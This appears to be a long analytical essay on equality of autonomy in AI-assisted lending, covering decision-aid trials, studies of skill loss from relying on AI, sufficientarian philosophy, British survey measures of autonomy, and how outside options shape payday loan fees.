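The best evidence comes from medicine. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or interactive tools that set out a decision, explain the benefits and harms of each option, and help people work out what matters to them. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) combined 209 randomised trials that compared these aids with usual care, which might include general information. The trials involved 107,698 participants and covered 71 different decisions.

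People who used the aids scored about 12 points higher on knowledge tests marked out of 100 and were 1.94 times as likely to judge risks accurately. For example, if 30 in 100 people judged risks accurately with usual care, about 58 would with an aid. The share who left the decision to the clinician was 28% lower. The reviewers had high confidence in all three results, and the 104 trials added in this update found effects in the same direction as the older trials.

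There was moderate evidence that people were more likely to make informed choices that matched their values when they used decision aids. The aids made no difference to regret. Using one during a consultation added about a minute and a half, while using one beforehand did not change the consultation's length, though only a few trials measured this.

These results show that competence depends partly on how others present a decision, which supports treating it as a level to reach. They don't show how many people reached any given minimum. An average gain of 12 points could mean that everyone improved by 12, or that half improved by 24 and the rest not at all. The trials also took place in medicine, where the people who offer help usually want the patient to understand, whereas a lender may earn more from a borrower who doesn't understand.

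### How people treat those who know less

Someone who sees that another person lacks information can inform them or decide for them. In *Knowledge and Freedom*, Grossmann (2024) tested whether people prefer to inform or to decide. In his first experiment, 300 students could let another person choose between a safe sum of money and a lottery, or impose one of the two. The students knew that the lottery had a one in five chance of paying nothing. The other person either knew these odds exactly or had seen between 0 and 1,000 sample draws. The more the other person knew, the less often students imposed a choice.

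A second experiment, with 600 students, produced these rates of intervention:

| What the other person knew about the odds | Students who imposed an option |
|---|---|
| Everything | 7.7% |
| Nothing | 22.0% |
| Either everything or nothing, with equal chances | 31.3% |

The highest rate is puzzling, because someone who may be fully informed should need less protection than someone who certainly knows nothing. Grossmann could only speculate about the cause. If the result holds elsewhere, it should worry designers, who often can't tell whether a user has understood.

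About 80% of students revealed the odds to an uninformed person when they could. Among 290 students who could both reveal the odds and impose an option, 24.1% of those who withheld the odds also imposed an option, compared with 6.4% of those who revealed them. Grossmann estimates that about 3% of students kept people uninformed and then used that ignorance as a reason to choose for them.

Students who intervened sometimes imposed an option the other person would not have wanted, even after learning which option that person preferred when fully informed. When student and chooser both preferred the safe sum, 79.6% of the students who intervened imposed it, compared with 52.2% when both preferred the lottery. In the lottery case, nearly half therefore imposed an option that neither person preferred. Only 23 students were in that case, but the difference was statistically significant.

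A larger study found the same preference for informing among the American public. In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) asked participants whether to step in when someone was about to make a financial decision while mistaken about the options. The University of Bergen's summary of the 14,000-participant study, *Paternalistic preferences in the United States* (2025), reports that over 80% supported giving information and about a third supported restricting the choice. Whether the person had miscalculated or received wrong information made no significant difference, though a luck egalitarian might have expected it to matter whose fault the mistake was.

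These experiments describe how people behave, but they do not show when intervention is right. The students also had nothing to gain from what the other person chose, whereas a lender profits from steering a confused borrower to one of its own loans.

### Losing competence by relying on AI

Help can also weaken the ability it is meant to support. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) distinguishes forced over-reliance, where people must use a system to avoid exclusion, from passive over-reliance, where they rely on it because they trust it too much or are tired of deciding. Ben's reliance would be forced if the lender accepted applications only through its assistant. Researchers have to test people without the help to find out whether reliance reduces their skill.

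Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students who practised without AI, but scored 17% worse than them in a later exam where no one could use AI. Another group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of full answers. They did even better in practice and scored about the same on the exam as students who had practised without AI.

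Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, then quizzed them without AI. Those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. Some participants who had asked the assistant to explain concepts did well, though they may already have been more eager to learn.

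Experienced professionals may lose skills after they start using AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the fall.

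None of these studies tested financial judgement. Most people rarely take out a loan, so borrowers may have little skill to lose and may be more at risk of never acquiring any. Lacking that skill would matter less if good help were always available, just as few people suffer from being slow at long division. But Ana's assistant belongs to the lender, and without some competence of her own, she could not tell when its advice served the lender better than her. Even a competent person can be misled by someone who knows more.

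The lender could measure the effect by giving the assistant to a random half of new borrowers and a plain table of costs to the rest. A month later, it could ask both groups to compare two unfamiliar loans without help. If the assistant's users did worse, the assistant would have been convenient but left them less able to compare loans on their own than the table did.

### Wrongful exclusion and empty clicks

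A competence check can exclude people who are able to decide. One sign is that failures are concentrated among older people, disabled people or those using a second language. Another is that people pass once someone explains the same facts differently. If the app blocks 200 borrowers who fail a quiz, and 150 of them pass after hearing the terms read aloud in simple words, the quiz was mostly measuring how well they read. An auditor should also count people who gave up before finishing, since they will not appear among the failures. It is also suspicious if the lender questions borrowers' competence mainly when they reject the loan it recommends.

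The opposite mistake is to accept a click as proof of understanding. In medicine, consent is valid only if the patient is competent, has received and understood the relevant information, and chooses voluntarily. A tick beside "I have read and understood the terms" establishes none of these. Signs of the mistake include borrowers accepting a long agreement within seconds, or nearly everyone ticking the box when few can explain what they agreed to. If 98% tick it and only 35% of a random sample can say what a late payment would cost, the lender has recorded consent from many people who did not understand the loan.

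People can repeat a fact without seeing that it applies to them, so asking Ben for the figure is not enough. The assistant could also ask him what would happen if his wages arrived a week late. If he can state the penalty but says he would just pay a week later at no extra cost, he needs another explanation before he decides.

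## Setting the minimum and measuring who falls below it

Equality of autonomy requires a minimum for everyone, so someone has to set it and identify the people below it. Ben may have some options and understand them fairly well, but an auditor still has to decide whether that is enough. Philosophers have argued mostly about what a minimum is for and how high it should be, while social researchers have tried to measure how much control people have.

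### Whether a minimum for all is equality

Suppose an auditor could score each person's autonomy from 0 to 10, with the minimum at 5. In society X everyone scores 4. In society Y half the people score 6 and the other half score 9. Three common views about fair distribution lead to these verdicts:

| View | What matters | Better society |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Smaller gaps between people | X |
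| Sufficiency | Everyone having enough | Y |
| Priority to the worst off | Benefits to people, which count for more the worse off they are | Y |

X has no gaps, so someone who cares only about equality must prefer it to Y, even though everyone in X is below the minimum and everyone in Y is better off than anyone in X. Most egalitarians would choose Y on balance, because they also care about other things. But they would still have to hold that X is better in one respect, although it is better for nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

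By this test, equality of autonomy is closer to sufficiency than to equality. It gives everyone an equal claim to the same minimum, which nobody forfeits by choosing badly. In a 2017 symposium in the journal *Law, Ethics and Philosophy*, the philosopher Pierre-Étienne Vandamme explains why this would satisfy only some egalitarians. Those who want people to relate to one another as equals can accept a minimum if it is high enough for that purpose, but those who care about comparative fairness want a justification for every gap that remains.

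Gaps above the minimum can also affect who reaches it. Elsewhere in the same volume, Julie Rose discusses Philip Pettit's view that citizens need enough resources and protection to stand as equals without depending on anyone's favour. Someone's standing depends partly on how their resources compare with other people's, so even this minimum limits the size of inequalities. In society Y, for example, the people who score 6 may soon fall below 6 if the people who score 9 own the only bank.

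### Sufficiency against priority

Sufficiency and priority agree about X and Y, but they can conflict when money is short. Suppose a lender can pay for advice that would raise ten people from 4 to 5, or advice that would raise ten others from 1 to 3. If the aim is to get as many people as possible to the minimum, the lender should help the people at 4. A prioritarian would usually help the people at 1. For example, if the value of a score is its square root, going from 1 to 3 adds 0.73 per person, while going from 4 to 5 adds 0.24.

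The people at 1 are far worse off and would gain twice as many points, so it seems wrong to pass them over just to reduce the number of people below the minimum. Another objection to sufficiency concerns people above the minimum. If nothing matters once everyone has enough, it makes no difference whether a benefit goes to someone at 6 or someone at 9.

Liam Shields tries to answer both objections in *Just Enough* (2016), the book the symposium discusses. He holds that there are weighty reasons to secure enough of certain goods for everyone, and that these reasons weaken abruptly, but don't vanish, once people have enough. If enough is 5 points, for instance, each point below 5 might count in full and each point above it for a fifth. Raising ten people from 1 to 3 would then be worth 20, and raising ten from 4 to 5 would be worth 10, so the worst off come first. A further point for someone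 at 6 would still be worth a fifth of a point.

Shields's main example of a good that people need enough of is autonomy, which he defines as living by one's own authentic judgements. His principle of sufficient autonomy requires that everyone have enough of it to form and revise their beliefs and plans freely. People have enough when they are well informed, can give reasons for their views, and are inclined to exchange reasons with others. Robert Huseby points out in the symposium that someone could meet these conditions while being coerced and having no options. Shields's list therefore describes a kind of competence and cannot replace the three conditions of equality of autonomy.

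Lasse Nielsen asks how reasons to benefit people above the minimum should weigh against reasons to benefit people below it. A policy might raise nine people from 6 to 9 and lower one person from 5 to 3. With the weights above, the gains are worth 5.4 and the loss 2, so the weights favour the policy even though it pushes someone below the minimum. Shields could avoid this by giving absolute priority to people below the minimum, but he would then have to accept verdicts that he rejects in other theories. For example, if the minimum is 5, absolute priority favours giving six people 5 each over giving five of them 1,000 each and the sixth 3.

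Nielsen accepts that verdict and argues that the large numbers are misleading. If a score of 5 stands for a secure income, decent housing, good health and good schools for one's children, it is hard to imagine a life 200 times better. His reply works less well on a ten-point scale, where a 9 could mean a wide choice of careers and a 6 a narrow one. Even so, absolute priority suits a guarantee that nobody can forfeit, since other people's gains should not override it. The drawback is that lifting one person to the minimum might use up money that could have done a great deal for many others.

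### Objections to a minimum of autonomy

Vandamme asks Shields why justice should not demand more equality. Some sufficientarians think inequalities above the minimum are harmless, but Shields leaves the matter open. Vandamme thinks this makes Shields's theory partial, so that it needs another principle for people who have enough. He also warns that well-off people, including most professional philosophers, should distrust principles that suit their own interests.

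Vandamme himself suggests some replies. People below the minimum need help urgently, and a minimum is politically easier to achieve than full equality and gives clearer guidance on what to do. An egalitarian principle can also apply above the minimum. These replies are good enough for an auditor, who can insist that a lender help people below the minimum without first settling how large other gaps may be. But if the men who use an app average 9 and the women average 6, an auditor who checked only the minimum would find nothing wrong, so the auditor should report that gap too.

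Huseby mainly objects that Shields never makes clear how much autonomy is enough. A person can always have more options or reason a little better. If "enough" means so much that any more would make no practical difference, no one has reason to want more than the minimum, and Shields has returned to the kind of sufficiency he meant to improve on. He could set the minimum lower, but he would then have to say how much autonomy it requires.

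Two of Shields's suggestions show how difficult it is to set the minimum. One is that we owe people enough autonomy that their answer counts when we ask whether they want more of it. Huseby replies that this level is too low, because severely oppressed people with hardly any options can answer that question perfectly well. The other comes from the example of a house buyer who does not know the risks but knows how to find out, perhaps by calling a surveyor. Huseby thinks this buyer already has, for practical purposes, all the autonomy the decision requires.

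His criticism is fair, but the examples do narrow the range for competence. The minimum is higher than being able to say that one wants more, and need not be higher than being able to find out what one needs to know. For a single decision, it is sensible to describe what a person at the minimum can do before attaching numbers, because people can debate a description much more easily than a 5 with no explanation. A borrower at the minimum might be able to get at least two loans that really differ, explain what happens if they pay late, and refuse the lender's offer without losing their home or going hungry.

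Danielle Zwarthoed disagrees with Shields about why people should have this minimum. She considers parents in conservative religious communities who want to keep their children out of lessons that encourage independent thought. Shields thinks such lessons should be compulsory because autonomy matters in itself. He doubts that an appeal to well-being would be enough, since autonomy may not improve every child's life. Zwarthoed answers that valuing autonomy for itself does not settle how to weigh it against a child's well-being. She also thinks the appeal to well-being is stronger than Shields allows. On Raz's account, which she adopts, people live well by succeeding at goals they have good reason to pursue, and without some autonomy they cannot check their reasons or recognize self-deception.

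One could reply that people often pick up worthwhile goals from their families without ever checking them, as Zwarthoed accepts. If so, the ability to check goals makes a good life more secure, but may not be needed to make one possible. Her argument still helps with setting the minimum, because she holds that people need more autonomy in societies where jobs, technology and beliefs change quickly, and less in an isolated community. By the same reasoning, someone who borrows through an app that charges penalties and renews loans automatically needs more competence than someone who borrows from a neighbour.

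### Why the conditions cannot be averaged

Suppose the minimum is 5, and a borrower scores 9 for independence from others, 9 for competence and 3 for options. The average is 7, which is above the minimum, even though this borrower has very few options. A second borrower who scores 6 on all three has a lower average, but is the only one of the two who meets the minimum on every score. The test should therefore be whether the lowest of the three scores is at least 5.

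Each condition needs its own minimum because a surplus of one does not make up for a lack of another. Someone with excellent judgement who is offered only one expensive loan still has no good option, and a long list of loans is little use to someone who can't tell them apart. Some sufficientarians, including Nielsen and David Axelsen, defend a similar rule for justice in general, under which people have enough only if they are above a separate threshold for each thing that matters.

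At least as many people fail under this rule as under any single test. If 10% of people fall below the minimum on each of the three conditions, the share who fall below on at least one could be anywhere from 10%, if they are the same people each time, to 30%, if there is no overlap. An auditor therefore has to count people rather than add up the three percentages, which can count the same person three times. Measurement errors also matter more, since each extra test is another chance for someone who has enough to score 4.9 by accident. People who score close to the minimum should be checked again before they are classified.

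### A British attempt to measure autonomy

The British government paid for one of the most thorough attempts to measure inequality of autonomy, long before the idea reached AI ethics. The Government Equalities Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission were building a system to monitor inequality in Britain. They could already measure unequal outcomes, such as pay, and unequal treatment, such as discrimination, but they lacked a good way to measure whether people could make and act on decisions about their own lives. Burchardt, Evans and Holder (2010) set out to design survey questions for this purpose in *Measuring Inequality*.

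They defined autonomy as the amount of choice, control and empowerment people have over their lives. After reviewing the literature, they divided it into three components and listed what stands in the way of each:

| Component | Barriers |
|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Conditioned expectations |
| Active or delegated decision-making | Passivity; coercion |
| A wide range of high-quality options | Structural constraints; lack of information, advice and support |

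A person needs all three for complete autonomy. Delegated decisions count because someone may sensibly ask a partner or an adviser to decide for them. Structural constraints include poverty, ill health, debt and a shortage of jobs.

The researchers show what the scheme adds by describing four versions of a woman who has no paid job. In the first, she has thought about it, wants time for her art and has the money to live on, so her situation is autonomous. In the second, paid work has never crossed her mind because of the norms she grew up with. In the third, her partner forbids it. In the fourth, she wants a job and nobody stops her, but she cannot find a suitable one. All four would look the same in employment statistics, although the last three lack autonomy and each would need different help.

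These components partly match the conditions of equality of autonomy. Both lists include options. The British scheme covers self-reflection, which is part of competence, but does not test whether people understand their options. It also covers coercion, which is close to what independence rules out, but someone can be in another person's power without yet feeling any pressure.

### What the interviews found

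Burchardt and colleagues first tested their questions in 34 hour-long interviews, in which people answered and then explained what they had taken each question to mean. The interviews were meant to find badly worded questions, so the researchers chose people with varied backgrounds rather than a representative sample. Voluntary organisations helped recruit the participants, who each received £15.

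For one question, people imagined a ladder with ten steps, from no choice and control over their lives at the bottom to the most at the top, and said where they stood. They interpreted the question differently. Some thought of the laws and government they lived under, while others thought of the course their lives had taken or of an ordinary day. Several thought a question about control over family life was about controlling their relatives. When asked where they would stand in five years, many said where they hoped to stand.

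The interviews also showed why one question was not enough. A woman with very little money placed herself high on the ladder because she alone decided what her household bought: "I control the buying if there is the money." But she had hardly any options. A single mother with two part-time jobs had thought carefully about her life, but she worked below her qualifications because her employers let her fit her hours around her children. She felt they took advantage of her dependence on them.

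Self-reflection was the hardest component to measure. Hardly anyone said they lacked a clear idea of how they wanted to live, but most participants agreed that they sometimes felt pushed around in life. They mainly blamed the government, their employers and circumstances in general.

### What the pilot survey found

The researchers then put the revised questions to 1,071 people through a national survey of private households in 2009. About half of the 2,010 households approached took part, and one randomly chosen person answered in each. The survey left out people in institutions such as care homes, who may have especially little control. Burchardt and colleagues ran the pilot to test the questions, and they warn that its figures do not describe the British population.

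Ten of the questions were general statements that people could agree or disagree with. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. If the scheme was right, the ten statements should have formed three groups, one for each component. They formed four groups, and two statements fitted none of them.

Each statement has a loading, a number that shows how closely it follows its group. The further a loading is from zero, the closer the link. The three groups that the researchers kept were:

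| Group | Statement | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Free to decide how to live | 0.567 |
| Decision-making | Free to plan for the future | 0.738 |
| Decision-making | Life is full of opportunities | 0.560 |
| Coercion | Sometimes pushed around in life | −0.941 |
| Options | Life has shaped itself without my choices | 0.417 |
| Options | No point trying to improve my life | −0.695 |

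The remaining group, meant for self-reflection, was too weak to use. Coercion formed a separate group, although the researchers had expected it to be the opposite of active decision-making. The analysis therefore supports the idea that autonomy has several parts, but only partly supports the researchers' choice of them.

The options group is the least convincing. Neither of its statements mentions options directly, and someone could agree with both because they were depressed. The statements' loadings also have opposite signs, even though agreeing with either suggests a lack of options. This may only reflect how the researchers coded the answers, but it is a reason to be careful about their decision to add the two together.

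People who took little part in decisions were also much more likely to feel pushed around, and somewhat more likely to see few options. The researchers found no link between feeling pushed around and seeing few options. This supports testing the conditions separately, since an auditor who measured only pressure would miss many people whose problem is a poor set of options.

The sample included 227 disabled people and 822 people without a disability. Disabled people were more likely to feel unable to take part in decisions and to see few options, but only slightly more likely to feel pushed around. This pattern, which a single autonomy score would have hidden, suggests that better options and a larger say might help disabled people more than measures against bullying alone.

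The researchers counted anyone on the bottom three steps of the ladder as having minimal choice and control over their lives. By this measure, 18% of people over 75 had minimal choice and control, compared with 8% of those aged 25 to 44.

Differences between social classes were larger still. In one comparison, 13% of people in managerial and professional jobs had minimal control, compared with 36% in supervisory and technical jobs and 30% in routine and semi-routine jobs. Burchardt and colleagues do not make clear which area of life these figures cover. They describe a general trend towards more control in higher classes, but here the middle group was the most likely to have minimal control. The whole sample had only 83 people in lower supervisory jobs, so the difference between 36% and 30% may well be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between managers and the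 other two groups.

Managers and professionals did worse on working time. Among people in work, 47% of them said they spent too much time at their jobs, compared with 19% of people in routine and semi-routine work. The researchers suggest that the managers may have freely chosen their long hours, because they reported a lot of control over their employment. This is doubtful, since 92% of all the people who worked too much said it was important to improve their work-life balance. Some of the managers may have had real control over what work they did but little over how much they had to do.

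### Counting people at risk

The pilot asked a series of linked questions about three areas of life. On major household expenses, people rated their situation and said who usually made the decisions, whether their own views had equal weight, and how important an improvement would be. The researchers looked for combinations of answers that suggested a lack of autonomy. For example, they treated people as possibly coerced if they did not decide alone and their views did not usually have equal weight. That described 90 people, or 8.4% of the sample.

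Another 32.1% appeared to face structural constraints, because their situation was not good and they wanted to improve it. This figure seems high, since only about 10% of people described their household finances as bad, very bad or worse. Among people who lived with others, 62 gave one of those answers, and 61 of them wanted an improvement. To reach 32.1%, which is 344 people, the researchers must have included many who had called their situation "alright". Whether those people fall below a minimum depends on where it is set.

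A short government summary of the work, *Measuring Inequality* (2010), reports that 14.8% of people were potentially unable to reflect on their situation. That figure is the sum of three overlapping groups of 9%, 1.9% and 3.9%, which the full report warns against adding together. The true share could be as low as 9%.

The questions on relationships are the most useful model for a test of independence. Respondents said whether they felt free to form or maintain a relationship of their choice, and whether they would feel able to leave one that made them unhappy. Of those who were married or living with a partner, 12.4% said they could rarely or never leave. Someone may give that answer even if their partner has never threatened them, because they have no money of their own or nowhere to go. An auditor could likewise ask borrowers whether they would feel able to turn down the lender's offer,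 and what they would do instead.

### People who report control they lack

Conditioned expectations, which economists and philosophers also call adaptive preferences, are a problem for any survey like this. People's experience can narrow what they hope for, sometimes so much that they can't imagine living differently. They may then say they have plenty of control because they no longer want anything they are unable to do.

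Burchardt and colleagues interviewed a man who had lived on benefits for years. He had about £50 a week before bills and called this perfectly adequate. When asked how often a lack of money kept him from things that mattered to him, he answered "sometimes", while people with much more money answered "often" or "always". Yet he also said he would like to go to social events more often. He described not having a paid job as his own choice, but the interviewer could see that a lack of confidence was holding him back.

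The researchers looked for this by comparing general answers with specific ones. They flagged people who called their situation poor but did not want it to improve, and people who lacked an equal say in decisions but were satisfied or wanted no change. Among pilot participants who lived with others and rated their household finances, 70 lacked an equal say over major expenses. About 16% of these 70 rated their finances as very good. Of those classed as possibly coerced, almost 40% reported little choice and control over these expenses, but 23% reported a lot.

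These answers do not prove that anyone's expectations have shrunk. A person may have left the bills to their partner because they find them boring, and be right to be content. The researchers acknowledge that their questions cannot distinguish such people from those who have given up. They recommend following up by asking what prevents people from improving their situation, and offering the answer that they have considered their options and this is the best available. They did not ask this for each area of life in the pilot because time and space were limited.

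Overruling what people say about their own lives also risks disrespecting them. An auditor who treats every contented poor person as deluded does not take their judgement seriously, which conflicts with the aim of promoting autonomy. A safer rule is to treat a mismatch as a reason to ask further questions, and to rely on records for matters of fact. If Ben puts himself on step 8 because he chose among five loans, the auditor should believe that he feels in control, but also check how many different lenders would have accepted him.

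Conditioned expectations can also distort comparisons between groups. If the people with the fewest options have also learned to expect the least, they will give higher ratings than better-off people would in the same circumstances. The real differences by class or disability could then be larger than the survey shows.

### Two claims about putting the principle into practice

Woodgate and Ajmeri found no example of anyone putting equality of autonomy into practice. The British study is a partial exception, because it measured inequality of autonomy but did not put the principle into effect. More than a decade earlier, its government-funded researchers had treated autonomy as something people can have unequally, divided it into components, and tried to find people who had too little. They set a cut-off at the third step of the ladder, but they chose it for convenience and did not draw on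 Fleurbaey's theory. Nobody in the pilot became entitled to anything by falling below it. For AI systems, Woodgate and Ajmeri's claim can stand as a description of the papers they reviewed.

Their other claim, that the principle applies only to individuals, is weaker. Each person does have their own claim to the minimum, and Ben's does not depend on how other men or other people in his district are doing. But once individuals have been scored, comparing groups takes only simple arithmetic, and Burchardt and colleagues did so by age, class and disability. Such comparisons can reveal causes that are hard to see in individual cases. In the pilot, 26% of working mothers with partners who answered the question said their views did not usually have equal weight in decisions about work and family time, compared with 7% of working fathers with partners. These figures come from only 46 mothers and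 42 fathers, so they illustrate what such a comparison could find but are not reliable estimates for Britain.

### The Relative Autonomy Index

Other researchers measure autonomy by people's reasons for acting. The Relative Autonomy Index comes from self-determination theory, a branch of psychology that places motives on a scale from outside pressure to personal conviction. For some area of life, such as how to earn or spend money, people say how true each of these explanations is for them, from 1 (never true) to 4 (always true):

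- They act to avoid punishment or gain a reward, or because someone makes them (external pressure).
- They act so that others will approve, or to avoid feeling ashamed (internalised pressure).
- They act because they believe in it themselves (personal conviction).

A common version of the index multiplies the answer on conviction by 3, then subtracts the answer on internalised pressure and twice the answer on external pressure. Scores range from −9 to 9. A woman who answers 4 for conviction, 2 for internalised pressure and 1 for external pressure scores 12 − 2 − 2 = 8. Another who answers 2, 3 and 4 scores 6 − 3 − 8 = −5.

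In *Measuring Autonomy* (2018), Vaz, Alkire and colleagues used a survey representative of rural Bangladesh to test whether the index behaved as the theory predicts, and what it added to the usual question of who makes decisions in a household. The difference matters because a woman may make a decision herself but only do what her husband's family expects, or share it with her husband and fully agree with the result. In *Context and Measurement* (2018), Greg Seymour and Amber Peterman compared the two kinds of measure in Bangladesh and Ghana, and found that the link between them varied with people's sex and country. Knowing who makes a decision is therefore not a reliable guide to whether that person acts from conviction.

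The index can detect pressure that the British question about being pushed around might miss, such as the wish to avoid disapproval. But it does not measure a person's options, and Burchardt and colleagues criticise theories of this type for leaving out whether a person had any choice. If Ben believes in paying his own way and wholeheartedly takes the only loan he can get, he could score 9. Conviction can also come from conditioned expectations. Because the formula adds points for conviction and subtracts them for pressure, strong conviction can offset considerable pressure. An auditor could use the index as evidence about independence, alongside separate tests of options and competence.

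### From measures to targets for a lending model

*Formalising Trade-offs Beyond Algorithmic Fairness* (Michelle Seng Ah Lee, Luciano Floridi and Jatinder Singh, 2021) suggests a way to use such measures through Key Ethics Indicators, which are numbers that show how far an algorithm serves the values of the organisation using it. Standard fairness metrics are the same for every system, but an organisation would choose these indicators to suit the decision at hand. It could then compare possible models on all the indicators to see the trade-offs between them.

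Suppose the lender is choosing between two models that decide whom to approve and which loans the app shows. Model 1 approves more people. Model 2 approves fewer, but refers applicants to other lenders likely to accept them. The lender tries each on 1,000 similar applicants and surveys them afterwards:

| Indicator | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved for a loan | 720 | 650 |
| Could get at least two distinct loans | 800 | 880 |
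| Could explain the cost of paying late | 950 | 880 |
| Could refuse the offer at bearable cost | 880 | 870 |
| Met all three conditions | 700 | 790 |

Model 1 does better on approvals. The average number of people who met each condition is about 877 for both models, but 90 more people reached the whole minimum under Model 2. Fewer of Model 2's applicants understood the cost of paying late, so the lender could try to explain that cost better before choosing between the models.

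The lender could then set targets, for example that at least 850 in every 1,000 applicants meet all three conditions, and that disabled applicants do so at nearly the same rate as others. Neither model meets these targets yet. Someone still has to judge where to set the targets and how many approvals are worth giving up to meet them, because the indicators can't determine either. But they now have to make those judgements deliberately, and the people affected can see and dispute them.

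Targets can also lead a lender to help the wrong people. With a headcount target, the easiest way to improve is to lift people from 4 to 5 and ignore those at 1, as in the objection to sufficiency. The lender can guard against this by also reporting how far people fall below the minimum. If three applicants score 4, 4 and 1 for options, their shortfalls from the minimum of 5 add up to 6 points. Raising the two at 4 to the minimum removes 2 of those points. Raising the third from 1 to 4 removes 3, but the headcount stays the same because that person is still below the minimum.

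If the lender surveys only its customers, it can hit the target even more easily by keeping out people who would fall below the minimum. It can reject applicants like Ben or make the form so tedious that they give up. The survey should therefore include everyone who started an application. Some of them will fall below the minimum because no other lender serves their area. This lender did not cause that and may be unable to change it, but it should still report them because they have the least power to refuse its terms.

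## Why free choice does not protect the party with less power

Suppose Ben understands every term of a loan and knows exactly what he wants, and nobody lies to him or threatens him. He may still get a bad deal because he has only one lender to ask. The 2021 work on lending algorithms supports its claim about asymmetry with examples like this one rather than with an argument.

### The argument from power

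As far as power is concerned, an argument for the claim could run like this:

1. Ben chooses freely and rationally. Nobody deceives or threatens him, and he takes the option that is best for him.
2. The lender sets the terms, and Ben can only accept or refuse them.
3. A rational person accepts any terms that leave them better off than their outside option.
4. The lender can therefore raise its fee until borrowing is barely better for Ben than his outside option. The worse that option is, the more he pays.
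5. It is unfair for one person to pay much more than another for the same loan merely because they have nowhere else to go.
6. Ben's choice can therefore be free and rational, and the result still unfair.

Most of this argument is ordinary economics, but step 5 makes a moral claim, and it is the step a critic is most likely to reject. The critic may say that Ben is better off with the loan than without it, and that the lender did not cause his other problems. But that does not make the price fair. If a sailor finds a drowning man and demands his life savings in return for a rope, the man does well to accept, yet few people would call the price fair. The comparison is imperfect, because many people think the sailor has a duty to throw the rope, while a lender has no similar duty to lend. But it shows that a price can be unfair even when both sides gain and the buyer agrees to it. It does not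 settle whether the lender also wrongs Ben by charging such a price.

Choosing "freely" here means choosing without being deceived or threatened, even from a poor set of options, so a person can choose freely and still be far below the minimum of autonomy.

### What Ana and Ben would pay

So far the lender has charged everyone about 75. Now suppose its AI assistant can quote each borrower a different fee. Making the loan costs the lender 20, including the risk that the borrower won't repay. Going without the money would cost Ben 150, perhaps because he could not repair his car and would miss work. Ana's credit union charges 10, and the trip and paperwork take time worth another 20 to her, so borrowing there costs her 30 in all.

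*PieArena* (2026), a test of AI negotiators, uses the negotiation research term BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement") for the value of a person's outside option. If the lender makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, Ben will pay up to 150 and Ana up to 30.

Many bargains are less one-sided than that. A standard way to predict them is the solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash, which *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) uses as a yardstick for AI negotiators. It picks the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, compared with making no deal. If the fee is f, the lender gains f − 20 and Ben gains 150 − f. The product of these gains is largest when they are equal, which happens halfway between 20 and 150:

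fee = (outside cost + 20) / 2

Ben therefore pays 85 and Ana pays 25. The formula treats borrower and lender as equally skilled, so the difference of 60 comes entirely from the borrowers' outside options.

Ben gains 65 from his loan and Ana gains 5 from hers, but Ben's gain is large only because his alternative was so bad. Judging the deals by how much each borrower benefits would therefore make Ben's deal look better.

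Requiring the lender to charge everyone the same fee might not help Ben. Suppose the lender makes take-it-or-leave-it offers to one borrower like Ben and one like Ana. It earns 130 if it charges 150 and loses Ana, but only 20 if it charges 30 and keeps both. The lower fee is more profitable only when there are more than 12 borrowers like Ana for each borrower like Ben. Borrowers with good alternatives can therefore protect those without, provided the first group is large enough and the lender has to charge everyone the same fee. An assistant that can identify borrowers without good alternatives and quote them a higher fee removes this protection.

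### Why bargaining skill is not enough

A deal with Ben creates a total gain of 130, the difference between the 150 he avoids losing and the 20 the loan costs. A deal with Ana creates a gain of 10. The fee depends on how much of that gain the lender keeps:

| Share of the gain kept by the lender | Ben's fee | Ana's fee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| 75% | 117.50 | 27.50 | 90 |
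| 50% | 85 | 25 | 60 |
| 25% | 52.50 | 22.50 | 30 |
| 0% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Better bargaining helps Ben more than Ana. If better advice cut the lender's share of the gain from 50% to 25%, he would save 32.50 and she would save 2.50. But with equal skill, they would pay the same only if the lender made no profit. Ben would have to win about 96% of the gain to pay 25, as Ana does with average skill. He would have to win 92% even to pay 30, which is what Ana would pay if the lender took the whole gain. If he could use the credit union on her terms, he would pay 25 without becoming better at bargaining.

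Skill is also useless if the lender won't bargain. An app that shows a fee and a button gives Ben nothing to negotiate.

Competition could help Ben more. If a rival with the same costs would also lend to him, the two firms could undercut each other until the fee was close to 20. In practice, having many lenders does not guarantee this. In *Payday Loan Pricing* (2009), Robert DeYoung and Ronnie Phillips examined 35,098 short-term loans made in Colorado between 2000 and 2006. They found signs of price competition in the early years, but it faded, and average prices rose towards the legal maximum.

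A high fee can also reflect the cost of the loan rather than the lender's power. Suppose people in Ben's position default more often, so that lending to him costs 70 instead of 20. With equal skill, his fee would rise from 85 to 110 because of the higher cost. An auditor should therefore compare each fee with the cost of lending to that borrower before blaming the fee on a lack of alternatives.

### Payday loans in the United States

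The 2021 work's main example is the payday loan, a small loan due on the borrower's next payday. It describes customers who cannot use banks, often because of their immigration status or because they work during banking hours, and who get trapped in debt at interest rates they cannot afford. According to the work, the rates may match the risk of default, but the result is still ethically undesirable.

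The point about access to banks needs correcting, because payday borrowers usually need an active bank, credit union or prepaid card account, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Most of them do lack cheaper credit. Neil Bhutta, Paige Marta Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman matched loan records to credit reports in *Payday Loan Choices and Consequences* (2015) and found that most applicants had no credit available on a card and that their average credit score was very low. This fits the argument from power, since these applicants had few good alternatives.

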